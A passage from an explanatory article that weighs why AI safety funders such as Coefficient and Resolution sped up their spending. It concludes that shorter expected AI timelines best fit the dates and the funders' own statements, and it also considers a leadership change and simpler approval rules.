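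**Shorter timelines.** The first reason Coefficient gives for urgency is that advanced AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says she now expects it sooner than she did because of faster progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of the systems. In 2025 Coefficient set up a team to plan specifically for advanced AI arriving within a few years. Resolution gives much the same reason for acting quickly.

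A funder's account of its motives isn't proof, and other things changed at the same time. The new head took over in early 2025, just before the growth sped up, and simpler approval rules would have raised spending regardless of when funders expected advanced AI to arrive. Coefficient also says most of its work would be worth doing even if advanced AI were far off. Still, of the four explanations, shorter timelines best fit the dates and the funders' statements, with expected wealth a close second. A handful of donors came to believe advanced AI was near and paid for research on it, while only about one American in a hundred named the subject as the country's main problem.
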